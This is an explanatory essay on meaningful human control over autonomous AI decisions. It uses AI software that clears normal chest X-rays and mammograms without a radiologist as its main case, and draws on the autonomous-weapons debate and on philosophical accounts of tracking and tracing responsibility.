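# Meaningful human control over high-stakes AI decisions, and whether AI may clear normal scans without a radiologist

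## How AI clears scans without a radiologist, and what oversight remains

Meaningful human control is enough human control over an autonomous system for its actions to remain morally attributable to people. The usual way to secure it is to have a person review each output before it takes effect. Some AI systems now make safety-relevant decisions without that review, and medical imaging is an unusually clear example. Companies sell software that analyses chest X-rays or mammograms (X-rays of the breast) and issues the reports for those it classifies as normal. No radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting such images, looks at these scans. All other scans go to radiologists as usual. This workflow is called normal-case exclusion.

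### One chest X-ray and one mammogram

Suppose a family doctor sends a man with a cough for a chest X-ray. A technician called a radiographer takes the image, which joins a worklist in the hospital's digital archive. A radiologist then opens it alongside the doctor's note, decides what it shows and sends the doctor a report. Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands received 80 to 100 chest X-rays a day, about half of them normal, and each took three to four minutes, according to a case study by Oxipit, the Lithuanian company whose software the hospital uses.

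In a normal-case exclusion, the software reads the X-ray before a radiologist does. It scores how likely the image is to show something abnormal and compares the score with a threshold, called the operating point. If the score is below the threshold, the software writes a normal report and the doctor can act on it at once. Otherwise the X-ray joins the radiologist's worklist as usual. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays* describes a Danish test of one such product, in which the two possible outputs were "high-confidence normal" and "not high-confidence normal". Oxipit expects radiologists to find most patients with the second label healthy too, so the label is not a diagnosis. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, propose a version for the United Kingdom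 that also lets the referring doctor ask a radiologist to look at an X-ray the software has cleared.

A screening mammogram starts differently, because the woman has no symptoms and no doctor has referred her. England's National Health Service (NHS) invites women every three years from the age of 50 until their 71st birthday, according to LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*. Two specialists read each mammogram, a practice called double reading that is standard in European programmes. If they suspect cancer, the programme recalls the woman for further tests. If they do not, she receives a normal result and waits for her next invitation. With a normal-case exclusion, if the AI scores her mammogram below the operating point, neither specialist reads it and she receives the same normal result.

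### The arithmetic of a missed cancer

An invented example shows what the operating point decides. Out of 10,000 women who attend screening, 50 have a cancer that the mammogram could reveal. The software sorts the mammograms like this:

| | AI reports as normal | Goes to radiologists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 1 | 49 | 50 |
| No cancer | 5,970 | 3,980 | 9,950 |
| Total | 5,971 | 4,029 | 10,000 |

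Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the software flags as abnormal, here 49 of 50, or 98%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it passes as normal, here 5,970 of 9,950, or 60%. Radiologists then read 4,029 mammograms instead of 10,000. Suppose they recall 300 women and further tests confirm 45 cancers. The radiologists have then missed four cancers and the software has missed one. Any of these five counts as an interval cancer only if a doctor diagnoses it before the woman's next scheduled screen, perhaps because she has felt a lump.

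Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because software that called all 10,000 mammograms normal would be right 99.5% of the time and find no cancers. Sensitivity matters more, especially in this workflow. Since no radiologist opens the 5,971 cleared mammograms, the programme can find at most the 98% of cancers that the software flags, however good its readers are.

Whoever sets the operating point has to balance missed cancers against the number of healthy scans radiologists must read. A lower threshold might catch the fiftieth cancer, but it would also send radiologists thousands more healthy mammograms. In the Danish test on chest X-rays, the software caught nearly all the abnormal scans but left most of the normal ones for radiologists. Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, ran it on X-rays from 1,529 hospital patients. It flagged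 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal ones, a sensitivity of 99.1%, but cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones, a specificity of 28.0%. Radiologists would therefore have had 7.8% fewer X-rays to read.

### Too many normal scans, too few readers

Even a modest saving appeals to departments that cannot keep up. Nash and colleagues report a 30% shortfall of radiologists in the United Kingdom, forecast to reach 40% by 2028, and estimate that 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report. The Royal College of Radiologists told LBC that more than a fifth of the country's breast radiologists are due to retire by 2030. European programmes read every screening mammogram twice, although Vara, a Berlin company that makes AI for breast screening, says around 97% are normal.

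AI that only helps a radiologist does not reliably solve this problem. Line Tveiten of Vestre Viken, a hospital trust in Norway, reported in AuntMinnie's *AI improves clinical workflows in European hospital system* that fracture-detection software benefited patients and other staff, but radiologists did not read faster, although the trust had expected them to. The economic case for normal-case exclusion is that taking an image off the worklist saves all the time a radiologist would spend on it, while helping a radiologist who must still open it saves only part of that time at best.

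The shortage of radiologists does not justify every such plan. Ireland's breast screening programme, BreastCheck, has begun consulting AI suppliers, and its notice to them cites a lack of radiologists. But The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State’s breast cancer screening* (2026) attributes the programme's missed targets to rising demand and a shortage of radiographers, who take the images. Software that reads mammograms does not help a clinic take more of them. Some of the pressure to adopt AI is also financial. In Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026), the head of New York City's public hospital system spoke of major cost savings and said AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" if the rules allowed.

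### What the software does and where the person stands

Most AI in radiology does not report cases on its own. Vara divides the software into three types by what it does. Computer-aided detection, on sale since the early 2000s, marks a region of the image for the radiologist to look at but does not assess its significance. Early versions marked far too many harmless spots. Computer-aided diagnosis, which spread with deep learning about a decade ago, also grades how suspicious a finding is or what type of lesion it might be. Autonomous AI reports the case in place of a radiologist.

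Some uses of AI reduce the number of people who read a mammogram from two to one. In June 2026 Vara (2026) listed among its recent approvals an "independent second reader" product, which replaces one of the two people in double reading. The NHS has started a trial, with nearly 700,000 women to take part, to test whether one specialist with AI assistance can do the work of two on most mammograms. Its national cancer director promised in NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* that "every scan will still be seen by a specialist". Normal-case exclusion, by contrast, leaves no human reader for the scans it clears.

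Engineers and lawyers say that a human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop supervises and can intervene, and a human out of the loop does neither. Writers on radiology apply these terms to the same workflow in opposite ways. Vara says its product keeps a human on the loop, while Nash and colleagues ask in their subtitle whether the human can be taken out of the loop.

The disagreement goes away once we specify what the person is supposed to supervise. Case-level oversight means that a person reviews each decision before it takes effect. System-level oversight means that people set, monitor and can stop the system, but do not review each decision. Normal-case exclusion gives up case-level oversight of the cleared scans but keeps, or should keep, system-level oversight of the software. A human is therefore on the loop for the system as a whole, but no human is in or on the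 loop for any single cleared scan.

The table includes a woman whose cancer the software passed as normal. Under double reading, two people would have had the chance to see her tumour, though both might have missed it. Under normal-case exclusion, people chose the operating point that let her mammogram through, follow the programme's statistics, and have the authority to return every scan to radiologists. They can learn that the software misses too many cancers without learning which patients have them. They have no reason to single out her mammogram from the 5,970 others in the same group, so they cannot help her in time.

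### What each system may do alone

The first device to work this way was IDx-DR, software that analyses photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) permitted its sale in April 2018. According to ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018), it gives the doctor one of two results: the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist, or the patient does not and should return for screening in 12 months. No specialist interprets the image before the result appears. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* (2018) records that the agency created a new category for the software, "retinal diagnostic software device", and placed it in Class II, the middle tier of risk.

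IDx-DR, which supporters of autonomous radiology often cite as a precedent, is only a partial one. The FDA's Malvina Eydelman said at the time, in remarks reported by The Hospitalist, that about half of people with diabetes do not get the recommended yearly eye examination. For many of those patients, the alternative to the software was no examination. In Europe, however, a radiologist would ordinarily read a chest X-ray or screening mammogram, and autonomous software removes that reading.

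ChestLink, Oxipit's product for chest X-rays, was the first to clear scans without a radiologist. It received a European CE mark in March 2022, according to AuntMinnie. A CE mark indicates that a product meets European Union law and allows the manufacturer to sell it across the European Economic Area. ChestLink is certified in Class IIb, the second-highest EU risk class for medical devices. The software may issue a final report on a chest X-ray that it classifies with high confidence as normal, and it must leave all others to a radiologist. Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* describes a staged introduction in which the software is first tested on the hospital's old images, then people validate each report, and only then does the software report autonomously. The company expected to reach autonomous reporting in early 2023. The Swedish firm Sectra (2026) bought Oxipit,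 including ChestLink, in April 2026.

Vara announced its own Class IIb certificate on 2 September 2026, the first for breast imaging. The software may report mammograms that it classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others. A programme could therefore drop from two readers to one for the mammograms that the software does not clear. The software may report mammograms only in organised population screening. *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, in The Next Web, points out that this excludes a woman who comes to a clinic with a lump. The certificate also covers monitoring software that returns a site to full radiologist reading when its performance signals leave set limits.

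### Certified is not the same as in use

A CE mark allows a hospital to buy the product, but it doesn't show whether anyone uses it without a radiologist. Information about such use comes mainly from the manufacturers, which calls for some caution. The Next Web found three different figures for the share of Germany's screening programme that runs on Vara's software: roughly 50%, more than 50% and more than 60%. These figures cover all uses of Vara's products, and none separately counts mammograms that the software reported alone. The large German study that the company cites in support of its certificate tested AI-supported double reading.

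No breast-screening programme appears to have switched to letting AI clear mammograms without a radiologist. Vara says any introduction depends on national guidelines and each country's readiness, and that programmes will not adopt the workflow at once. Neither its announcement nor the independent coverage names a programme that has adopted it. Ireland is still consulting suppliers, and in the NHS trial a specialist reads every mammogram.

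ChestLink has had four more years, but its record is harder to interpret. The hospital in Leiden tested it on about 20,000 chest X-rays and found that it could report 15 to 20% of them as normal. Oxipit acknowledges that the hospital has not moved to fully autonomous reporting, because a physician must validate the result first. In Norway, Vestre Viken began a pilot in 2025 in which ChestLink writes preliminary reports for radiologists. The trust's implementation leader calls use without their review a "future goal" in Oxipit's announcement (2025). British hospitals cannot use ChestLink on its own because, as Nash and colleagues explain, the law there requires a human to sign the report.

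The remaining case is Lithuania, where Kaunas City Polyclinic uses ChestLink for preventive check-ups of employees and drivers so that healthy people can go home quickly, the company told AuntMinnieEurope for *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*. The most detailed account is of Šeškinės Poliklinika, a large public clinic, where Oxipit says ChestLink autonomously reports about 80% of the chest X-rays taken for occupational health checks. The head of radiology there says the examining physician proceeds without waiting for a radiologist. But according to the same account, reimbursement rules still require radiologists to sign off on all reports. If both statements are true, a radiologist signs the report after the decision has already taken effect, perhaps without looking closely at the image, and that signature would not amount to case-level oversight.

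The clinic's 80% is much higher than the Danish test would suggest. In that test the software cleared 28% of normal X-rays, and at that rate it could clear no more than 28% of any queue, even if every patient were healthy. Either the X-rays of job applicants are much easier to classify than those of hospital patients, which is plausible, or the clinic runs the software at a more permissive setting. A count of missed disease at the clinic would settle the question, but Oxipit does not publish one.

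The closest example of AI routinely excluding normal scans comes from a company's account of mostly healthy workers in one country, where a signature is still required. Wider use depends mainly on law, guidelines and acceptance, because the products are already certified for it. If hospitals and screening programmes go ahead, people will still choose the software, set its operating point and be able to switch it off, but they will not see the scans it clears. They need to settle beforehand whether control over the system also gives them control over each decision to call a scan normal.

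## Where the demand for meaningful human control came from

Long before radiologists had to, campaigners and military planners asked whether control over a system extends to each of its decisions. They were concerned with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention once a person has switched them on. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where. The people who run a normal-case exclusion know as little about individual scans.

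### Article 36 and the word "meaningful"

In 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence published a doctrine note on unmanned aircraft. It described a drone that searches an area for a certain kind of target and reports to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. According to the note, letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step" and could be legal. Yet in March 2013 a defence minister assured the House of Lords that weapons would always be under human control.

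*Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British organisation that works on the law of weapons, starts from the tension between these two statements. Someone sets limits to a mission even when the weapon is fully autonomous, so a government can promise "human control" in that minimal sense without giving anything up. Article 36 asked instead for meaningful human control over individual attacks. Under its proposal, operators and planners must have adequate information about the target area, why the system has suggested a particular object, the aims of the mission and the effects the weapon will have in that area. A person must start the attack by a positive act, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. One attack may include several objects, but control is no longer meaningful if the weapon goes on to make further attacks that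 each need separate consideration.

UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, observed that people had begun to drop "over individual attacks" from the phrase, which left open whether they meant control of the weapon system, of its critical functions or of each attack. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum to UN delegates, applied it to the selection and engagement of targets. The same ambiguity arises when a hospital says that people control its software.

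### How much control is enough

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), begins with an example of control that is plainly not meaningful. A person sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on, knowing nothing about the target or the consequences. Article 36 (2015) also insisted that control must be more than pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction.

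A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range also depends entirely on sensors and computers. Horowitz and Scharre think the pilot is nevertheless in control, because she combines their data with what she knows about the weapon and the situation to judge whether the attack is lawful. They conclude that meaningful control has three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of the weapon.
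2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
3. Designers have tested the weapon, and operators have the training to control it effectively.

Horowitz and Scharre also argue that a definition should not rule out weapons that armies have long used without controversy. They therefore reject the standard that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics and other experts, proposed in 2014. That standard required a commander to have full awareness of the target area and a means of stopping the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that armies have lacked such awareness since the catapult, and that nobody can stop a stone after throwing it.

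ICRAC's chair still kept both demands. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey (2018) draws on psychology to argue that people under time pressure reason quickly and automatically, so they accept a machine's suggestion and ignore missing evidence. For example, someone may take a man firing a rifle for an enemy and miss the wolf among his goats. Sharkey therefore grades human supervision by how much room it leaves for slow thought. The last column of this table adds rough equivalents from radiology, which his paper does not discuss.

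| Level | Division of labour | Sharkey's verdict | Nearest equivalent in radiology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal | A radiologist reads the scan without AI |
| 2 | The program lists targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person really deliberates | AI marks regions for a radiologist to assess |
| 3 | The program selects a target and a person must approve | Unacceptable | AI drafts a report and a radiologist signs it |
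| 4 | The program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | Unacceptable | AI's report takes effect unless a radiologist stops it in time |
| 5 | The program selects and attacks without a person | Unacceptable | Normal-case exclusion |

Level 3 is a form of case-level oversight, and Sharkey rejects it because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. He cites an experiment by the engineer M.L. Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only had to approve it were significantly less accurate. A single experiment on missile operators cannot establish that radiologists behave the same way. If they do, a hospital that has them sign its AI's normal reports moves from level 5 to level 3 and still has no acceptable control.

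Sharkey's verdict on level 5 conflicts with established military practice. At least 30 countries, according to Horowitz and Scharre, have defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft without anyone approving each shot. People set the rules of engagement, decide when to activate the system and watch it so they can turn it off. This system-level oversight has raised few legal objections in decades of use. But it failed early in the Iraq War, when the American Patriot system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Sharkey blames the short time operators had to veto the shots. Horowitz and Scharre cite the same incident as a real example of an accountability gap, in which a weapon strikes the wrong target and nobody answers for it.

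### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States had adopted different wording before Article 36 published its proposal. The Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09* (November 2012) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department kept the phrase in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the earlier directive, and CNAS (2023) calls the phrase a centrepiece of the American position at the UN. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the old ambiguity, and the Arms Control Association noted that the new version still does not explain what "appropriate levels" are.

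"Judgment" is a weaker requirement than "control over individual attacks". A commander who studies a weapon's test results and then releases it over an area has exercised judgment, regardless of what it hits. The directive is much more specific about what must happen before the weapon is released. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or request the operator's input. Trained operators need a clear way to switch its functions on and off. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, and a substantial change to the algorithm or the operating environment requires a new review.

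The policy may have changed since. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, but no new text appears to be public. Bloomberg obtained a revised targeting doctrine that the military had approved in April, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI does so "with human monitoring". The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

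### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on its legal status. Brazil, Austria and five other countries then proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. Around 100 states supported such rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

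The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a treaty at once. In a General Assembly committee a month earlier, 163 states had called for immediate negotiations. After more than a decade of talks, there is still no treaty that defines sufficient human control, and health regulators have no agreed standard to borrow.

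### Dignity against error rates

Much of the dispute comes down to two moral arguments. The first says that a machine should not kill without a human decision, however accurate it is. Horowitz and Scharre attribute it to the philosopher Peter Asaro, who derives the requirement of human control from rights to dignity in the Geneva Conventions. Its steps are roughly these:

1. To kill a person deliberately without violating their dignity, someone must first consider whether that person should die.
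2. Only a moral agent, who understands what a life is worth and could decide to spare it, can do this.
3. A machine is not a moral agent.
4. A weapon that kills without a human decision therefore violates the victim's dignity, even if a soldier would lawfully have fired at the same person.

The main reply is that the first step would also make ordinary artillery fire wrong. A crew shelling a position does not consider each person there, and the law has long permitted that. Defenders can adopt a weaker premise, that someone must decide on the attack even if nobody considers each victim. But a commander who releases an autonomous weapon over a valley for an hour has also decided on an attack. The disagreement is then about how much ground and time one decision can cover, which dignity alone does not settle.

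The roboticist Ronald Arkin starts from the conduct of soldiers. His argument runs as follows:

1. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians unlawfully, often out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge.
2. A machine has none of these emotions and need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when the target is uncertain.
3. Machines could therefore come to break the laws of war less often than soldiers do.
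4. Between two ways of carrying out a lawful mission, an army should prefer the one that wrongly harms fewer people.
5. If such machines become available, armies should prefer them.

Nobody has yet demonstrated the third step in battle, but Article 36 objects to more than the lack of evidence. The law forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and no formula defines "excessive". Commanders have to make a moral judgment, and the law develops as they and others argue about such judgments. Someone could count whether a machine mistakes fewer farmers for fighters than people do, but it is much harder to tell whether it makes fewer errors of proportion, because there is no agreed list of correct answers. Horowitz and Scharre also worry that a faulty autonomous weapon could attack many wrong targets before anyone stops it.

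### From targets to patients

A screening programme is meant to help the woman it invites, who shares its aim of finding cancer early, whereas a weapon is meant to harm its target, who has good reason to want it to fail. A weapon also does its harm by force, while software that clears a mammogram can harm a woman because no radiologist then looks at the scan, and one might have seen her tumour.

The dignity argument does not carry over to medicine, because its first step concerns deliberate killing and nobody who sets an operating point intends a patient's death. A patient may have some other claim to a human reader, but that claim needs a separate argument. Article 36's demand for a positive human act also depends on killing, since it makes restraint the default and the target lives if nobody acts. In screening, inaction leaves a cancer untreated. The cautious default is to send a doubtful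 scan to a radiologist, which software can do without anyone's approval.

The argument for deliberating about each case is harder to dismiss. Each attack requires a new judgment about civilians and military advantage, whereas every screening mammogram is read to answer the same question. Chest X-rays fit this contrast less well, because a radiologist reads them alongside the referring doctor's note. An unremarkable image may deserve a longer look if the patient has been coughing up blood, and a score based on the image alone doesn't reflect that. Article 36's demand for contextual information therefore still partly applies to chest X-rays.

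Other requirements apply almost unchanged. Whoever sets the operating point needs to know how many cancers the software misses, of what kinds and in which patients. Without those figures, choosing a threshold is not much better than pressing the button when the bulb lights up. Limits based on testing matter for the same reason as in the American directive. Software that works on one population or type of scanner may fail on another. Vara's certificate sets such a limit by restricting the software to organised screening.

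The ability to intervene is more useful in a hospital than on a battlefield, because a missile strike can't be undone but stored scans can be read again. If a screening programme discovers a fault in its software, radiologists can reread the scans that the software cleared and call back the women whose cancers it missed. Rereading helps less the longer a tumour has been growing, and it depends on someone checking for faults.

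Missile defence shows that governments accept, in narrow circumstances, a system that people supervise without approving each decision. The American directive exempts these defences from senior review when an operator supervises them, they fire at objects and the attack is too fast or too large for people to handle. Supporters of normal-case exclusion might cite this as proof that people can control a system without approving each decision, but a mammogram concerns a person and can usually wait a few days. A backlog of scans resembles a mass attack in that the cases outnumber the people available, but a health service, unlike a ship under fire, can train more readers.

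Arkin's argument, by contrast, is stronger in medicine. Patients want fewer errors, and a screening programme can count missed cancers, though slowly, whereas nobody can count disproportionate attacks in the same way. Accountability is the part of the weapons debate that is least developed for hospitals. Horowitz and Scharre want an identifiable person to decide to deploy lethal force, and a chain of command usually provides one. When AI clears a scan, the manufacturer, the regulator, the screening programme and whoever chose the threshold all have a part in the decision. Philosophers have since proposed two conditions that do not assume a military setting. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and its outcomes must be traceable to someone who understands the system and their own responsibility for it.

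## Control as responsiveness to reasons and traceability to a person

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed both conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) because they thought the weapons debate lacked a theory of what the popular phrase "meaningful human control" meant. To develop one, they drew on the debate about free will, where philosophers ask when a person has enough control over her actions to be responsible for them.

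### Guidance control

Some philosophers argue that nobody can be responsible for an action if ordinary causes, such as genes, upbringing and circumstances, fully explain it. Compatibilists think a person can still be responsible if those causes work through her in the right way. Their view suits a theory of human control over machines, because if responsibility depended on a special human power to escape causation, it might vanish as soon as a machine took over part of a decision.

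In their influential 1998 compatibilist theory, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that a person is responsible for an action if she has guidance control over it. Guidance control requires that the process leading to the action, which they call the mechanism, be moderately responsive to reasons and be her own.

A mechanism responds to reasons if, in a wide enough range of circumstances, the person would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. A man with agoraphobia might see someone in the street whom he could rescue without serious risk. He knows he should go out, but his phobia stops him. Powerful drugs, brain injuries and threats can also stop people from doing what they see they should do. Fischer and Ravizza require only moderate responsiveness, since a person who sometimes ignores a good reason is still responsible for what she does.

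Control requires more than responsiveness to reasons. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are the brainwasher's. The mechanism behind a person's decisions must also be her own, and it is her own if she has taken responsibility for it. This means she sees that her decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame her for the effects, and she has proper evidence for both beliefs. If she settles an important matter by tossing a coin, she cannot blame the coin, because she knew it was random when she chose to use it.

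### Tracking and tracing

Fischer and Ravizza were thinking of mechanisms inside one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the mechanism to include the machines and other people through which someone acts. In their account, responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, and ownership of the mechanism becomes the tracing condition. When a hospital installs software that clears chest X-rays, it changes the mechanism by which it decides that an X-ray is normal.

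Under the tracking condition, a system must be demonstrably "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many devices and layers of software separate a person from the effect. The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief is knowledge only if it would change with the facts, as a thermometer's reading changes with the temperature. For example, a tennis fan might leave the room while Federer is beating Nadal in a Wimbledon final, return to see Federer serving for the match, switch off the television and conclude that he has won. But rain had stopped play, and the channel was showing the previous year's final. Federer later wins, so her belief is true, and she had good grounds for it. She still did not know it, because she would have believed the same if he had lost.

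A system has to track two things in this way:

- It must track the relevant facts. If a scan shows disease, the system flags it, and if the scan did not show disease, the system would not.
- It must track the relevant reasons. If people had good reason to want a different result, the system would behave differently.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that software can meet the condition without being perfect, and say that the required reliability depends on the purpose. One missed tumour therefore doesn't prove that a system has stopped tracking disease, just as it wouldn't prove that a radiologist had.

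High accuracy doesn't prove that a system tracks the relevant reasons. In one reported example, a program learned to sort photographs of wolves and huskies without a mistake, but it relied on the snow behind most of the wolves and would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. Software for chest X-rays might likewise learn to recognise the portable machine that a hospital uses for patients too ill to leave their beds. It would do well in tests at that hospital but could still clear the X-ray of a very sick patient who had walked in. To find such a fault, a tester has to try cases in which the shortcut would give the wrong answer.

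The tracing condition rests on the idea that responsibility can go back to an earlier moment. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. With a machine, the earlier choice may belong to somebody else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore require at least one person, among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, who meets both of these requirements:

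1. She understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
2. She understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards her because of those effects and her role.

A system needs to meet both conditions to be under meaningful human control, but meeting them does not make its use right. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The attack is unlawful, but she has meaningful control over it. A hospital manager who knowingly accepts more missed tumours to save money could also have meaningful control over the software.

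### Why control does not need an operator

Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. In the weapons debate, the legal scholar Mark Roorda argued that commanders can control a weapon that attacks without anyone's approval, provided they have followed a planning procedure that limits its use to situations where it will do what they intend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can control a system from a distance and through technology. They object only that commanders who follow the procedure may still not understand the weapon.

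A person with a button, however, may have no meaningful control. She may influence only a minor part of the process. She may have too little information, like someone who fires a weapon whenever a light bulb comes on. Or she may have the information but lack the time or skill to respond to it, or misjudge what the system can do.

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from recruitment that closely resembles normal-case exclusion. Software scores applicants' video interviews, and everyone above the employer's pass mark goes to the next round. A manager may have the final say over who gets the job, but if she signs off the software's recommendations without assessing the candidates herself, she has authority she is unable to use. A radiologist who signs a batch of normal reports after other doctors have acted on them, as may happen in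 Lithuania, is in an even weaker position.

On this account, human oversight of each case is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control. Sharkey's scale would rule out normal-case exclusion from the start, but this account does not. Whether exclusion meets its conditions depends on how a hospital designs the rest of the pathway.

### Near and distant reasons

A system usually has to respond to many reasons at once. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) give the example of a driver who steers right to leave the motorway, get home, go to bed early and do well at work the next day. They place such reasons on a scale by how closely each one influences what the system does. Proximal (near) reasons are simple and usually come just before the action. Distal (distant) reasons include long-term plans and, further away still, the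 laws and values of a society.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the scale to explain what went wrong when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry in 2016 and killed its driver. The car would have braked if he had pressed the pedal, so it responded to his proximal intentions. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car did not respond to that intention. It failed to detect the lorry, and it was not designed to slow down and stop when he ignored its warnings to take over. They conclude that more human intervention does not always bring more meaningful control, and that better automation can sometimes increase such control.

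In normal-case exclusion, the operating point reflects a distal reason, which is the balance the programme has chosen between missed cancers and its readers' time. The programme could change that balance by changing one number, and the software would sort thousands of scans differently the next morning. The software may track this reason better than a group of radiologists, who each apply a slightly different standard. Proximal reasons are harder for it to track, because they arise from a particular patient and may not be visible in the scan.

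### A smoker whose X-ray looks normal

Suppose a lifelong smoker goes to his doctor with a cough and has lost a lot of weight without trying. The doctor suspects lung cancer and sends him for a chest X-ray, which looks normal. This does not rule out cancer, because a tumour may be hidden behind the heart or too small to see.

Now suppose a healthy bus driver has an X-ray at a routine check-up, and it looks exactly the same as the smoker's. Software that uses only the image will give both men the same score and the same normal report. There is a strong reason to investigate the smoker further but not the bus driver, and the software cannot respond to that difference. Better training on images would not help, because even software that never missed a visible tumour would have to treat identical images identically.

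A radiologist who has read the doctor's note can treat them differently. She might look again at the places where tumours are easy to miss, compare the image with an older one, or recommend a CT scan, which shows the chest in much more detail. Some radiologists would do none of this on a busy afternoon. But the process can at least respond to the smoker's symptoms, and a hospital could measure how often it does.

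The tracking condition applies to the whole pathway, so it may still be met even if the software cannot take symptoms into account. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio stress that people within the wider system can supply the responsiveness that a device lacks. The referring doctor knows that her patient smokes and has lost weight, so she could order a CT scan despite the normal report. Under the British proposal by Nash and colleagues, she could also ask a radiologist to look at the X-ray.

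The right to ask for a second look only makes a difference if doctors use it in cases like this one. The doctor must know that software wrote the report without taking her note into account. If the report looks like any other, she may reasonably assume that a specialist has considered her suspicion and found nothing. Asking must also be quick. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that users have a duty to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and that designers must not make this check unduly difficult. They also want evidence that people are able and motivated to play the part a design gives them. A hospital could collect this evidence by counting how often doctors ask for a second look when a patient with warning signs receives a normal report. If they hardly ever do, the pathway does not respond to the smoker's symptoms in practice.

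A hospital could instead sort patients before the software sees any images. It could include questions about weight loss, coughing up blood and smoking on the referral form, and send patients with certain combinations of answers straight to a radiologist. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest giving separate lanes to automated cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. Sorting patients first seems safer than relying on a later request, because no one has to doubt a report that says everything is fine. But it depends on the doctor filling in the form properly.

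More automation might also improve tracking without adding a person. Software that combined the image with the referral note could give the smoker and the bus driver different results, but it could not account for the weight loss if the doctor had left it out of the note.

Screening mammograms raise the problem less often, because the women have no known symptoms. But a woman might mention a new lump to the radiographer during the scan. The radiographer then needs a way to stop the AI from clearing her scan, or at least to refer her to a doctor. Otherwise the AI could clear the scan without anyone following up on the lump.

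### Whose reasons must the system track?

The people involved in the smoker's X-ray have different reasons. He wants to know whether he has cancer, his doctor wants help finding out, the radiology department wants fewer images to read, and the manufacturer wants to sell software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that whose reasons count is a moral question to settle for each kind of system, and that the people concerned may include designers, legislators and policymakers as well as users.

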